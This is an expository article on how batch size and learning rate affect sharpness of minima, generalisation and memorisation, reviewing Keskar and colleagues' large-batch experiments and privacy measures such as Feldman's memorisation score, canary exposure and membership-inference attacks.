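# Sharp minima and the large-batch generalisation gap: how training configuration affects what a model memorises

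## Batches, curvature and what it means to memorise a training example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights so that the network's outputs on a set of examples, such as labelled photographs, come closer to the correct ones. The people training the network choose, among other things, how many examples to use for each change (the batch size) and how big the change is (the learning rate). *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) reported that the same networks did worse on new data after large-batch training than after small-batch training. The large-batch networks also ended up in "sharp" minima, where a slight change to the weights greatly increases the training error. A further argument is that networks in flatter minima store less detail about individual training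 examples. If so, batch size and learning rate affect privacy as well as accuracy.

### Training in batches

The loss measures how wrong a network is on an example. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and about 2.3 when it is 10%. The training loss $L(w)$ is the average loss over all the training examples for a network with weights $w$.

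The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small enough step the other way lowers the loss. Working out the gradient over all the data for every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it instead from a random batch $B$ of examples:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \ell_i(w_{\text{old}})$$

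Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $\nabla \ell_i$ is its gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each use of the formula is one update. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Most training runs on small datasets last many epochs, so the network processes each example repeatedly.

With 50,000 training examples, an epoch consists of 200 updates at a batch size of 250 and 10 updates at a batch size of 5,000. After 100 epochs, both runs have processed five million examples, but the small-batch run has updated its weights 20,000 times and the large-batch run 1,000 times.

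The updates also differ in kind. A batch's gradient is an average over a random sample, so it misses the full gradient by a random amount, the gradient noise. The variance of that noise falls as one over the batch size, as it does for any average of independent draws. Going from 250 to 5,000 therefore makes the variance 20 times smaller and the typical error about 4.5 times smaller. (Sampling without replacement trims the variance by roughly another tenth once the batch is a tenth of the data.)

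Raising the batch size while leaving every other setting alone also changes the noise, the number of updates and how far the weights can travel from their starting point. Holding the number of updates fixed creates a different problem. The large-batch run then needs 2,000 epochs instead of 100, so the network sees every example 20 times as often, which may itself affect memorisation. A claim that large batches cause some effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the experimenter held constant.

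### Minima and curvature

Suppose a network had a single weight and its training loss were the parabola $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$. The minimum is at $w = 0$, where the slope $aw$ is zero. The second derivative, $a$, is the curvature. Moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by $0.005a$. This is 0.005 if $a = 1$, which makes the minimum flat, and 0.5 if $a = 100$, which makes it sharp. Both parabolas have the same lowest point, so the final training loss would not distinguish them.

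With many weights, the Hessian $H$ takes the place of $a$. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, one for each pair of weights. Close to a minimum, moving the weights by a small vector $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}d^{\top}Hd$. The eigenvalues of $H$ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, so a small step of length $r$ in a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$.

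The Hessian of a network's loss has one eigenvalue per weight, and these can be combined into a single "sharpness" in different ways. For a network with two weights, a minimum with curvatures 100 and 1 is sharper than one with curvatures 60 and 60 if sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, but flatter if it is the sum of the eigenvalues (101 against 120). Researchers use both measures, and others, so any finding about sharpness is about the particular measure used.

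### Two gaps with one name

"Generalization gap" has two meanings in this literature. Keskar and colleagues use it for the test accuracy a network loses when trained with large batches instead of small ones. Elsewhere it usually means the difference between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. It is plainer to call the first the large-batch gap and the second the train-test gap.

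One of Keskar's networks shows both. It classified the small photographs of CIFAR-100, a standard dataset with 100 categories.

| | Small batch (256) | Large batch (10% of the data) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training accuracy | 99.10% | 99.57% |
| Test accuracy | 63.08% | 57.81% |
| Train-test gap | 36.0 points | 41.8 points |

The large-batch gap is the difference between the two test accuracies, 5.3 points. Both runs fitted the training data almost completely, so this gap is close to the amount by which the train-test gap grew. That relation fails if one of the runs underfits, because a model can have a small train-test gap and still do poorly on test data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) trained a network on a benchmark of shopping records, then repeated the training with a heavy penalty on large weights. The train-test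 gap shrank from 10.2 points to 1.6, but test accuracy also fell, from 87.5% to 76.2%.

### Measuring memorisation and leakage

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation by leaving one example out. The memorisation score of training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[h(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr[h'(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $h$ is a model trained on the full dataset, $h'$ is a model trained on everything except example $i$, and the probabilities cover the randomness of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. If training runs that include an odd photograph of a bee label it correctly 95% of the time, and runs without it do so 20% of the time, its score is 0.75. A typical bee scores near zero, because the other bees are enough. So does an example that the model never manages to learn.

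Feldman shows that the average memorisation score over the training set equals the gap between training and test accuracy, in expectation and up to the negligible effect of removing one example. This is because the score's first term averages to training accuracy, and its second averages to accuracy on examples the model has not seen, which is test accuracy. For the CIFAR-100 network above, this implies an average score of about 0.36 after small-batch training and 0.42 after large-batch training. Any change that lowers test accuracy while the network still fits all its training data must raise average memorisation, regardless of what happens to the curvature.

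Estimating each score to within about 0.1 by direct retraining would take millions of runs for 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 to 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example was in some training sets and missing from others, so the same models could be used to score every example. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more.

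The memorisation score suits classifiers. For models that generate text, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted random sequences in the training data and measured how much likelier the model found them than alternatives of the same form. In one test they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, trained a model, and ranked all the billion nine-digit numbers that could have filled the slot. Exposure is the base-two logarithm of the number of candidates minus that of the planted sequence's rank:

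| Rank | Candidate | Bits needed to encode the sentence | Exposure of a planted number at this rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 281265017 (planted) | 14.63 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 281265117 | 18.56 | 28.9 |
| 3 | 281265011 | 19.01 | 28.3 |
| 500,000,000 | the middle of the list | | 1.0 |

The planted number ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differs from it by one digit. Random digits don't help predict financial news, so the model could only have learned them from the sentence that contained them.

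A model may not output a sequence even when its exposure is high. In this test the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0, although the planted number starts with 2, so a user who accepted the top suggestion each time would have missed it. Verbatim extraction is the stricter test, which checks whether some prompt makes the model produce the training text. In the same work, when given the opening words and the first three digits, the model completed a planted social security number, even though it had only about 600,000 weights for five megabytes of text and training had stopped at the lowest loss on held-out data. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists a graded version of this test, which counts how many training examples contain the extracted string. The count helps distinguish a string that may be common knowledge because it appears in thousands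 of documents from one that appears in a single document and may be somebody's phone number.

Membership inference is an easier task for the attacker, who only has to decide whether a given example was in the training data. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) treats it as the most general form of leakage. This leakage can be harmful by itself. If a hospital trained a model on patients with one disease, knowing that someone was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, measured success by the attack advantage, which is the true positive rate (the share of members the attacker identifies) minus the false positive rate (the share of non-members the attacker wrongly labels as members). An attacker who answers "member" whenever the model gets the label right has a true positive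 rate equal to the training accuracy and a false positive rate equal to the test accuracy, so the advantage of this crude attack is exactly the train-test gap. Better attacks have a larger advantage, but sometimes only slightly. For Khalil's shopping-records network, the measured advantage was 13.9% with a train-test gap of 10.2 points, and 1.7% with a gap of 1.6 points under the heavy weight penalty.

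Advantage is an average over everyone in the data, and so, in effect, is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots true against false positives. The AUC equals the chance that a random member gets a higher suspicion score than a random non-member, so 50% means guesswork. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, objected to such averages by comparing two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both attacks have the same overall accuracy, but B is useless, while A does serious harm to one person in a thousand. Carlini, Chien and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes this kind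 of measure as the usual one.

The choice of measure can reverse a verdict. On a network for CIFAR-10, the ten-category sibling of CIFAR-100, an attacker who flags every low-loss example as a member is right about 59% of the time. At a 0.1% false positive rate the same attacker catches nobody, because an easy photograph has a low loss whether or not it was in the training set. The likelihood-ratio attack from the same 2021 paper corrects for this one example at a time:

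1. Train many models of the attacker's own, half of them with the target example and half without.
2. Record each model's confidence in the correct label, and rescale it so that the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one curve to the "with" models and one to the "without" models, then see which of them better explains the confidence of the model under attack.

This attack identified 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 25,000 members and as many non-members, that means correctly identifying about 2,100 members and wrongly flagging 25 non-members. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still treated it as the state of the art. Like Feldman's score, the attack compares models trained on the example with models that were not.

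### Why accurate models still give examples away

Feldman argues that achieving the best possible accuracy on new data can require a model to memorise particulars of its training data.

Each category in a real dataset is a mixture of subgroups. "Bird", for example, covers many species in many poses and settings. A few subgroups are common and many are rare, so in a dataset of $n$ examples, some will appear exactly once. Memorising the label of such an example improves accuracy on future data if its subgroup has a frequency of around $1/n$, because similar examples will turn up again, but gains nothing if the example is a one-off anomaly or a labelling error. The two cases look alike when seen only once, so a learning algorithm can get the accuracy from the useful examples only by memorising the useless ones too.

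In the simplest version of Feldman's model this becomes an inequality. The expected error is at least the best possible error plus $\tau_1$ times the expected number of lone examples that the algorithm fails to fit, where

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbf{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbf{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

and $\alpha$ is the unknown frequency of a subgroup. The fraction is the frequency one should expect of a subgroup after meeting it exactly once. For 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the $i$-th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/i$), $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are alone in their subgroup. An algorithm that does not fit them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, in a problem with ten equally common categories where the best possible error is about 15%.

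The argument assumes that a model can't do well on a subgroup before seeing a member of it, and that subgroup frequencies have this long-tailed shape. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. An apparent counterexample came from Arpit and colleagues, who found in 2017 that some forms of regularisation (restraints on how closely a model can fit its data) make networks worse at learning random labels but barely hurt their accuracy on true ones. They concluded that learning does not need memorisation. Feldman replies that nearly all of those networks still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test data, so they were memorising a great deal.

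Feldman and Zhang looked for the effect directly. Removing the 32% of ImageNet examples with high scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 points for removing as many at random, which is a fairly thin margin. Their better evidence comes from CIFAR-100, where they found 1,015 pairs in which a single memorised training image clearly raised accuracy on a single test image. Removing the training images in those pairs cut overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of the loss was on the paired test images, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. Some of this is an artefact, since the strongest pairs are mostly near-duplicate photographs, but more than 80% of the influences they found were weaker than those.

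If rare examples are the ones that a model has to memorise, they should also be the easiest to detect, and experiments have found that they are. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 deliberately mislabelled images to CIFAR-10 and found them far easier to detect than ordinary images. In models that were not overfitted, Khalil and colleagues found that the examples still vulnerable to attack were often outliers within their category. Average performance is a poor guide to this vulnerability. Some CIFAR-10 models in the 2021 study had identical train-test gaps but differed a hundredfold in the share of members that the likelihood-ratio attack identified. Yeom and colleagues had already proved that, in an extreme case, a deliberately altered training algorithm can produce models that generalise almost as well as normal ones but allow anyone with a key to identify the training examples.

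### From batch size to leakage

The claim that small batches protect privacy by finding flat minima needs three links to hold.

- **Batch size to sharpness.** Smaller batches, or higher learning rates, have to lead training to flatter minima, and not merely to more updates.
- **Sharpness to generalisation.** Flatter minima have to do better on new data. The parabola gives the intuition. If the loss on new data is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1, the flat minimum costs 0.005 and the sharp one costs 0.5.
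- **Sharpness to leakage.** Flatter minima have to reveal less about individual examples. To keep the loss within 0.005 of its lowest value, the weight must be right to within 0.1 in the flat parabola and to within 0.01 in the sharp one, which takes about 3.3 more bits. Those extra bits could hold details of the training data, although nothing in the picture says that they must.

The link between sharpness and leakage is the easiest to confuse with an effect of test accuracy. Average memorisation equals the train-test gap, so a sharp minimum with worse test accuracy will leak more on average even if sharpness itself has no effect. Comparing models of equal accuracy, or looking at the rare examples that averages hide, gives a better test of whether sharpness matters. Models of equal accuracy could still differ in what they leak. *The Secret Sharer* includes two language models with nearly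 identical accuracy but different training settings, and under one of those settings nine copies of a planted sequence were enough to make it extractable.

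## The experiments that linked large batches to sharp minima

Large batches speed up training because many processors can work on the examples in a batch at the same time, whereas the updates have to happen one after another. A cluster of machines therefore has much more work to share at each update with a batch of 5,000 than with a batch of 250. Practitioners had long noticed that large batches also made networks less accurate. Keskar and colleagues cite *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), a collection of practical advice on training networks, for this observation. *Decoupling the Data Geometry from the Parameter Geometry for Stochastic Gradients* (Schaul, Zhang and LeCun, 2012) likewise reports that stochastic gradient descent sometimes generalises significantly better than descent on the full gradient.

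Keskar and colleagues attributed the lost accuracy to sharp minima. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already argued in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better, on the grounds that their weights take fewer bits to describe. Keskar and colleagues added the connection to batch size and a way to measure sharpness in networks with millions of weights.

### Six networks at two batch sizes

The experiments used six networks. F1 and F2 are fully connected, meaning every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. F1 classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and F2 assigns pieces of recorded speech from the TIMIT dataset to one of 1,973 classes. The other four are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. C1 (shallow) and C2 (deep) classify images from CIFAR-10, and C3 (shallow) and C4 (deep) classify images from CIFAR-100.

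Keskar and colleagues trained all six networks with ADAM, a variant of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The small batch was 256 examples, and the large batch was 10% of the training data, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR, 6,000 for MNIST and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT. They trained each configuration five times from different random starting weights, each time until the training loss stopped improving. Other optimisers gave similar results for the large batches.

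| Network | Data | Training accuracy, small / large batch | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Test accuracy lost | Sharpness, small / large batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | MNIST | 99.66% / 99.92% | 98.03% / 97.81% | 0.2 points | 1.23 / 205.14 |
| F2 | TIMIT | 99.99% / 98.35% | 64.02% / 59.45% | 4.6 points | 1.39 / 310.64 |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 99.89% / 99.66% | 80.04% / 77.26% | 2.8 points | 28.58 / 707.23 |
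| C2 | CIFAR-10 | 99.99% / 99.99% | 89.24% / 87.26% | 2.0 points | 8.68 / 925.32 |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 99.56% / 99.88% | 49.58% / 46.45% | 3.1 points | 29.85 / 258.75 |
| C4 | CIFAR-100 | 99.10% / 99.57% | 63.08% / 57.81% | 5.3 points | 12.83 / 421.84 |

Large-batch training gave lower test accuracy on all six networks, by more than the spread between repeated runs. In most cases the large-batch runs fitted the training data as well as the small-batch runs did, so the gap wasn't caused by a failure to train. F2 is a partial exception. Its large-batch runs averaged 98.35% accuracy on the training data, with a standard deviation of about two points, so underfitting may explain some of its lower test accuracy.

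Keskar and colleagues argue that the large-batch gap is not overfitting. By overfitting, they mean that test accuracy peaks during training and then falls as the network picks up the quirks of its training data. Test accuracy for F2 and C1 instead levelled off, at a lower value with large batches, so stopping the large-batch runs early would not have helped.

The point about early stopping is fair, but it doesn't settle anything about memorisation, which depends on the gap between training and test accuracy. That gap keeps widening if training accuracy climbs while test accuracy stays flat. Keskar and colleagues attributed the gap to the choice of network and did not pursue it.

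### Measuring sharpness with a box

The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian would be the natural measure of sharpness, but Keskar and colleagues thought they would take too much computation for large networks. They instead looked for the highest training loss they could reach by changing each weight by up to about a thousandth.

1. Draw a box around the trained weights. Weight $w_i$ may move by up to $\epsilon(|w_i| + 1)$ in either direction. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a weight of 2 may move by 0.003 and a weight of 0.05 by 0.00105.
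2. Search the box for the highest training loss. An exact search is out of reach, so they ran ten iterations of L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser for problems with limits on each variable. The result can fall short of the true maximum.
3. Subtract the loss at the trained weights, divide by one plus that loss, and multiply by 100.

As a formula, with $d$ for the move and $C_\epsilon$ for the box:

$$\text{sharpness} = 100 \times \frac{\max_{d \in C_\epsilon} L(w + d) - L(w)}{1 + L(w)}$$

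After successful training $L(w)$ is close to zero, so the sharpness is roughly 100 times the rise in the loss.

The parabola with curvature 100, which counted as sharp in the earlier example, has its minimum at $w = 0$. Moving the weight by the allowed 0.001 raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.001^2 = 0.00005$, which gives a sharpness of 0.005, far below the 925 of large-batch C2. A parabola in one weight would need a curvature of about 18.5 million to score 925.

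A much smaller curvature is enough for C2, because it has about 15 million weights and the box lets all of them move at once. By Pythagoras, moving each weight by 0.001 moves the network a total distance of $0.001 \times \sqrt{15{,}000{,}000}$, or about 3.9. If the steep direction involves all the weights equally and the loss stays parabolic that far out, a curvature of 1.2 raises the loss by about 9 at that distance. A ball of radius 0.001 would have limited the total distance to 0.001. The "small neighbourhood" therefore lets the network as a whole move far even though each weight changes little, so the score depends on the loss well away from the minimum as well as on the curvature at the minimum.

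In terms of loss, these scores mean that the search within the box raised the average training loss by about 0.09 for small-batch C2 and about 9.3 for large-batch C2. Assigning equal probability to all ten categories gives a loss of only 2.3. Changing each weight by about a thousandth can therefore make a network's predictions far worse than guessing, even if it originally classified 99.99% of its training images correctly.

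The large-batch minimum was sharper on every network, by a factor of about 9 for C3 and more than 200 for F2. The size of the increase was a poor guide to how much accuracy a network lost. On F1, sharpness rose about 170-fold and test accuracy fell by 0.2 points, while on C3 sharpness rose about 9-fold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. A close correspondence shouldn't be expected, because the tasks differ and F1's accuracy was already near the maximum.

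The sharpness scores are also rough. If the loss is parabolic near a minimum, halving the width of the search box should cut the rise in loss to a quarter. When Keskar and colleagues repeated the measurement with the box halved to $\epsilon = 0.0005$, the score for small-batch C2 fell from 8.68 to 2.07, about as expected. Across all twelve minima, though, the scores fell by factors ranging from about 1.5 to 5.3. Some of this variation must come from losses that aren't parabolic, and some may come from stopping the search after ten iterations. Such errors could explain a 1.5-fold difference between scores, but probably not a 100-fold one.

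A handful of steep directions can also dominate a worst-case search, even if the minimum is flat in all the others. Keskar and colleagues therefore repeated the search inside a random 100-dimensional slice of the space of weights. The large-batch minima were still sharper than the small-batch ones, by factors of about 12 to 84. For C2, the small-batch score was 0.95 and the large-batch score was 25.09.

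They also sampled the loss around the large-batch solutions and found that it rises steeply in only around 5% of the dimensions and is fairly flat in the rest. A "sharp minimum" is therefore closer to a ravine than to a pit with steep walls on every side. In a network the size of C2, 5% would still be some 750,000 directions, which may be why a random slice of only 100 dimensions is enough to detect the difference in sharpness.

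### Plotting the loss between two solutions

The best-known pictures from the study are simpler than the box measure. Keskar and colleagues took one small-batch solution $w_s$ and one large-batch solution $w_\ell$, and plotted the loss along the straight line through both:

$$f(\alpha) = L(\alpha w_\ell + (1 - \alpha) w_s)$$

The loss curve has a wide valley around the small-batch network at $\alpha = 0$ and a much narrower one around the large-batch network at $\alpha = 1$. The large-batch valley also looked narrower along a curved path between the two solutions.

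Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a nine-layer network and batches of 128 and 8,192. At first, the large-batch minimum was again the sharper one. When they added weight decay, a common setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every update, the large-batch minimum became the wider one. The small-batch network still did better on test data, so sharpness in these plots did not predict generalisation.

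The difference in apparent sharpness came from the scale of the weights. The network used batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each unit to a standard spread, so multiplying all the weights that feed a unit by ten doesn't change what the network computes. It does make the minimum look flatter, because a step of a given length disturbs large weights less than small ones. Without weight decay, the large-batch run ended with smaller weights, so its minimum looked sharper. With weight decay, the small-batch run's minimum looked sharper, because its weights had shrunk more over its many more updates.

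Li and colleagues corrected for this by measuring each step relative to the size of the filter it changes (the group of weights feeding one unit). With this correction, the large-batch minima, which had higher test error, were again sharper, but the difference in sharpness was much subtler.

The same problem probably affects the box measure. Keskar and colleagues set the box's width to $\epsilon(|w_i| + 1)$ so that the score would not depend on scale. But most weights in networks like these are far smaller than 1, so the "+1" dominates and the box is almost the same size whatever the weights are. All six of their networks use batch normalisation, which can let weights shrink without changing a network's predictions. If two trained networks compute exactly the same thing but one has weights ten times smaller, that network's score can be about 100 times higher. The hundredfold differences in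 the table are therefore not good evidence of hundredfold differences in anything that affects the network's predictions. The corrected plots from Li and colleagues do suggest that the direction of the effect is real.

Later work using other measures has also found that sharpness rises with batch size. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses a score that accounts for how strongly the network's predictions respond to each weight. On MNIST, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 at a fixed learning rate increased this score from about 388 to 71,656, and test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, the score rose about sixfold over the same range. Accuracy there was highest at a batch size of 128, because the runs at 32, which produced the flattest network, had not finished converging after 30 epochs.

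### Thresholds, distances and warm starts

Keskar and colleagues also trained F2 and C1 at a range of batch sizes, for 100 epochs each, to find where test accuracy starts to fall. Accuracy held until the batch size reached a threshold of around 15,000 for F2 and around 500 for C1, or roughly 2% and 1% of the training data, and then dropped sharply. Their explanation is that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp valleys, but is too weak to do so above the threshold.

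Two features of this experiment make it hard to interpret. First, sharpness rose fastest at batch sizes below the threshold and much more slowly around it, where accuracy dropped. If sharpness controlled accuracy directly, one would expect both to change most at the same batch sizes. Second, every run lasted 100 epochs, so larger batches also meant fewer updates. C1 made about 10,000 updates with batches of 500 but only 1,000 with batches of 5,000.

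The number of updates may also explain why small-batch runs ended 3 to 10 times further from their starting weights than large-batch runs did. Keskar and colleagues saw this difference as support for the idea that small-batch training explores, while large-batch training "zooms in" on the nearest minimum. But on CIFAR, the small batch gives about 20 times as many updates per epoch. Those extra steps would carry the weights 20 times as far if they all pointed the same way, and about 4.5 times as far if they pointed in random directions. The observed ratio is therefore roughly what one might expect from the extra updates alone, provided that the runs lasted a similar number of epochs and took steps of similar size.

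Early in training, when the loss was still high, the large-batch and small-batch runs of F2 and C1 were about equally sharp. As the loss fell, the large-batch runs rapidly became sharper, while the small-batch runs stayed about the same for a while and then became flatter. The large-batch runs therefore moved into a sharp region as they fitted the data, rather than starting in one and getting stuck there.

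The warm-start test is the most informative of these experiments. Keskar and colleagues trained a network for 100 epochs with a batch of 0.25% of the data and saved the weights after every epoch. They then started a 100-epoch large-batch run from each checkpoint. Runs from the first few checkpoints had no better test accuracy than ordinary large-batch runs and also ended in sharp minima. From some later checkpoint onwards, the runs ended in flatter minima and had test accuracy comparable to that of the small-batch run.

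This shows that large-batch updates are not always harmful. Once small batches have brought the weights to a good region, large batches can complete the training there. Keskar and colleagues therefore suggested starting with small batches and switching to large ones later.

It is less clear that the small-batch phase helps by adding noise, because it also adds many updates. With batches of 0.25% of the training set, an epoch has 400 updates, while a whole 100-epoch run with batches of 10% has 1,000. A run that starts from the 50th checkpoint has therefore had 20,000 extra updates as well as 50 epochs of extra noise. The failure of the earliest checkpoints is weak evidence that the number of updates isn't the whole explanation. Even three small-batch epochs more than double the total number of updates, but a few thousand updates may not be enough.

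### Whether sharpness causes the lost accuracy

In their 2016 preprint, Keskar and colleagues listed five possible causes of the large-batch gap, crediting Yann LeCun for them:

- Large-batch training overfits.
- It explores less, and settles in the minimum nearest to the starting point.
- It finds a different kind of minimum, which generalises worse.
- It makes too few updates.
- It ends at saddle points, where the loss is level but still falls away in some directions.

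They concluded that their data strongly supported the explanations based on exploration and on different minima. They went further and described convergence to sharp minima as "the cause" of the poor generalisation.

The main comparison can't establish that sharpness lowers test accuracy. Sharpness and accuracy changed together when the batch size changed, but this would also happen if something else about large batches affected both. The obvious candidate is the number of updates. Training until the loss stops improving partly addresses this, because it gives the large-batch run as long as it needs to fit the training data, but the weights may still be changing in ways that would help on new data.

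The learning rate is another possible explanation. The released demonstration script, *plot_parametric_plot.py*, trains with batches of 256 and 5,000 from the same starting weights, using ADAM's default settings, and so the same learning rate, for both. Each run lasts 20 epochs, or 3,920 updates for the small batch and 200 for the large one. A learning rate that suits small batches may not suit large ones, though the runs behind the published tables may have used other settings. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), a direct reply, addressed the problem of too few updates.

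A better test of the causal claim is to vary something other than the batch size and see whether sharpness and accuracy still change together. Keskar and colleagues did this when they tried to fix large-batch training, and the results don't fit their own explanation well.

Their most successful fix was data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of the images. They flipped them, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to a fifth of their width or height. The small-batch networks in this comparison also trained on augmented images.

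| Network | Small-batch test accuracy, augmented | Large-batch test accuracy, augmented | Large-batch sharpness, plain | Large-batch sharpness, augmented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 83.63% | 82.50% | 707 | 232 |
| C2 | 89.82% | 90.26% | 925 | 469 |
| C3 | 54.55% | 53.03% | 259 | 104 |
| C4 | 63.05% | 65.88% | 422 | 271 |

On C2 the large batch matched the small one in test accuracy (its 0.4-point lead is well within the variation between runs), and on C4 it was 2.8 points ahead. Both large-batch networks were still sharp. Keskar and colleagues did not report sharpness values for the small-batch networks trained with augmentation, but described them as similar to their earlier results, 8.68 for C2 and 12.83 for C4. That would make the large-batch minima dozens of times sharper for C2 and about 20 times sharper for C4, with no loss of test accuracy.

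The C4 result is less convincing than it looks because the small-batch baseline may be too low. Augmentation barely changed small-batch C4's accuracy, which was 63.08% without it and 63.05% with it, but added 5 points to small-batch C3 on the same dataset and 8 points to large-batch C4. The C2 result doesn't have this problem, and it alone refutes the simple version of the claim, that a sharper minimum by this measure always means worse test accuracy.

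Augmentation made the large-batch minima flatter by a factor of 1.6 to 3, and accuracy rose at the same time. The flattening may not explain the rise, because augmentation also gives the network more varied images to learn from, which should improve accuracy regardless of curvature.

A second repair, which they called conservative training, gets more out of each batch before moving on to the next. At each step the network minimises

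$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_k \rVert^2$$

where $L_B$ is the average loss on the current batch, $w_k$ is the current set of weights, and the second term discourages large moves away from it. Keskar and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 and solved this approximately, with three iterations of ADAM per batch.

On C4 this closed most of the gap. Large-batch test accuracy rose from 57.81% to 62.51%, compared with 63.08% for the small batch, while sharpness only fell from 422 to 355. On F2, contrary to the sharpness explanation, accuracy rose from 59.45% to 61.94% as sharpness tripled from 311 to 928. Accuracy on C3 did not improve. Since the method takes three steps per batch instead of one, the extra updates explain its gains at least as well as reduced sharpness does.

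Keskar and colleagues also considered reducing sharpness directly, by minimising the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. They judged that this would take too much computation, although the later method SAM approximates much the same idea with much less. They instead tried two related techniques, adversarial training (which uses inputs altered to cause the network to make errors) and stability training. Neither improved test accuracy or made the minima flatter, so these results are weak evidence about whether flatness would have helped.

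They concluded that the repairs "do not completely correct the problem", because the minima stayed relatively sharp. This treats sharpness itself as the problem, even though augmented C2 had no remaining accuracy gap. They suggested that the remaining sharpness might indicate sensitivity to images outside both the training and test sets, which is possible, but none of these experiments tested it.

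Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, give further evidence that sharp minima can generalise well. They measured flatness as the volume of the region around a minimum where the training loss stays below a threshold. With the training data held fixed, larger batches led to smaller volumes and lower test accuracy on MNIST, consistent with the results of Keskar and colleagues. They then measured the volumes around networks trained on much more data, using only a small subset of that data to compute the loss. These networks were in sharper minima of the subset's loss than networks trained on the subset alone, but they generalised far better.

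This shows that a sharp minimum can generalise well, but it is no argument for seeking out sharp minima, because those networks generalised better as a result of the extra data. Fan and colleagues suggest that whether flatness goes with accuracy depends on how the minimum is reached, and that the two do go together when the batch size is varied.

The study by Keskar and colleagues is therefore good evidence that, with their training settings, large batches led to worse test accuracy and to sharper minima, by their measure. It is much weaker evidence that the sharpness caused the lower accuracy. They left several questions open, including how common sharp and flat minima are, and whether a better choice of architecture, starting weights or algorithm could steer large-batch training away from the sharp ones. They also had no proof that large-batch training must converge to sharp minima. Their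 explanation that noise knocks the weights out of narrow valleys was an intuition that fitted the experiments, but they did not calculate how much noise it takes to escape a valley of a given curvature.

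## How batch size and learning rate could select flatter minima

Keskar and colleagues guessed that gradient noise pushes the weights out of sharp minima, and later researchers modelled this mathematically. Others proposed that training leaves a sharp minimum mainly because its steps are too large for the minimum's width. Both accounts predict that small batches lead to flatter minima when the learning rate is fixed, but their predictions differ when the learning rate changes too.

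### Escape by noise

Let $B$ be the number of examples in a batch. A batch's gradient is the full gradient $\nabla L$ plus noise with covariance $C/B$, where $C$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. Suppose training makes $k$ updates, and the weights move so little that $\nabla L$ and $C$ barely change. The full gradient moves the weights by $-k\eta\nabla L$. The noise adds a random displacement with covariance $k\eta^2C/B$, because the covariances of independent draws add.

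Now measure time by the total learning rate used so far, $t = k\eta$. The steady movement is $-t\,\nabla L$ and the covariance of the random part is $t\,(\eta/B)\,C$, so the learning rate and batch size appear only as the ratio $\eta/B$. For small steps this becomes a stochastic differential equation, which describes a smooth path with random jitter $dW$:

$$dw = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{\eta/B}\;C^{1/2}\,dW$$

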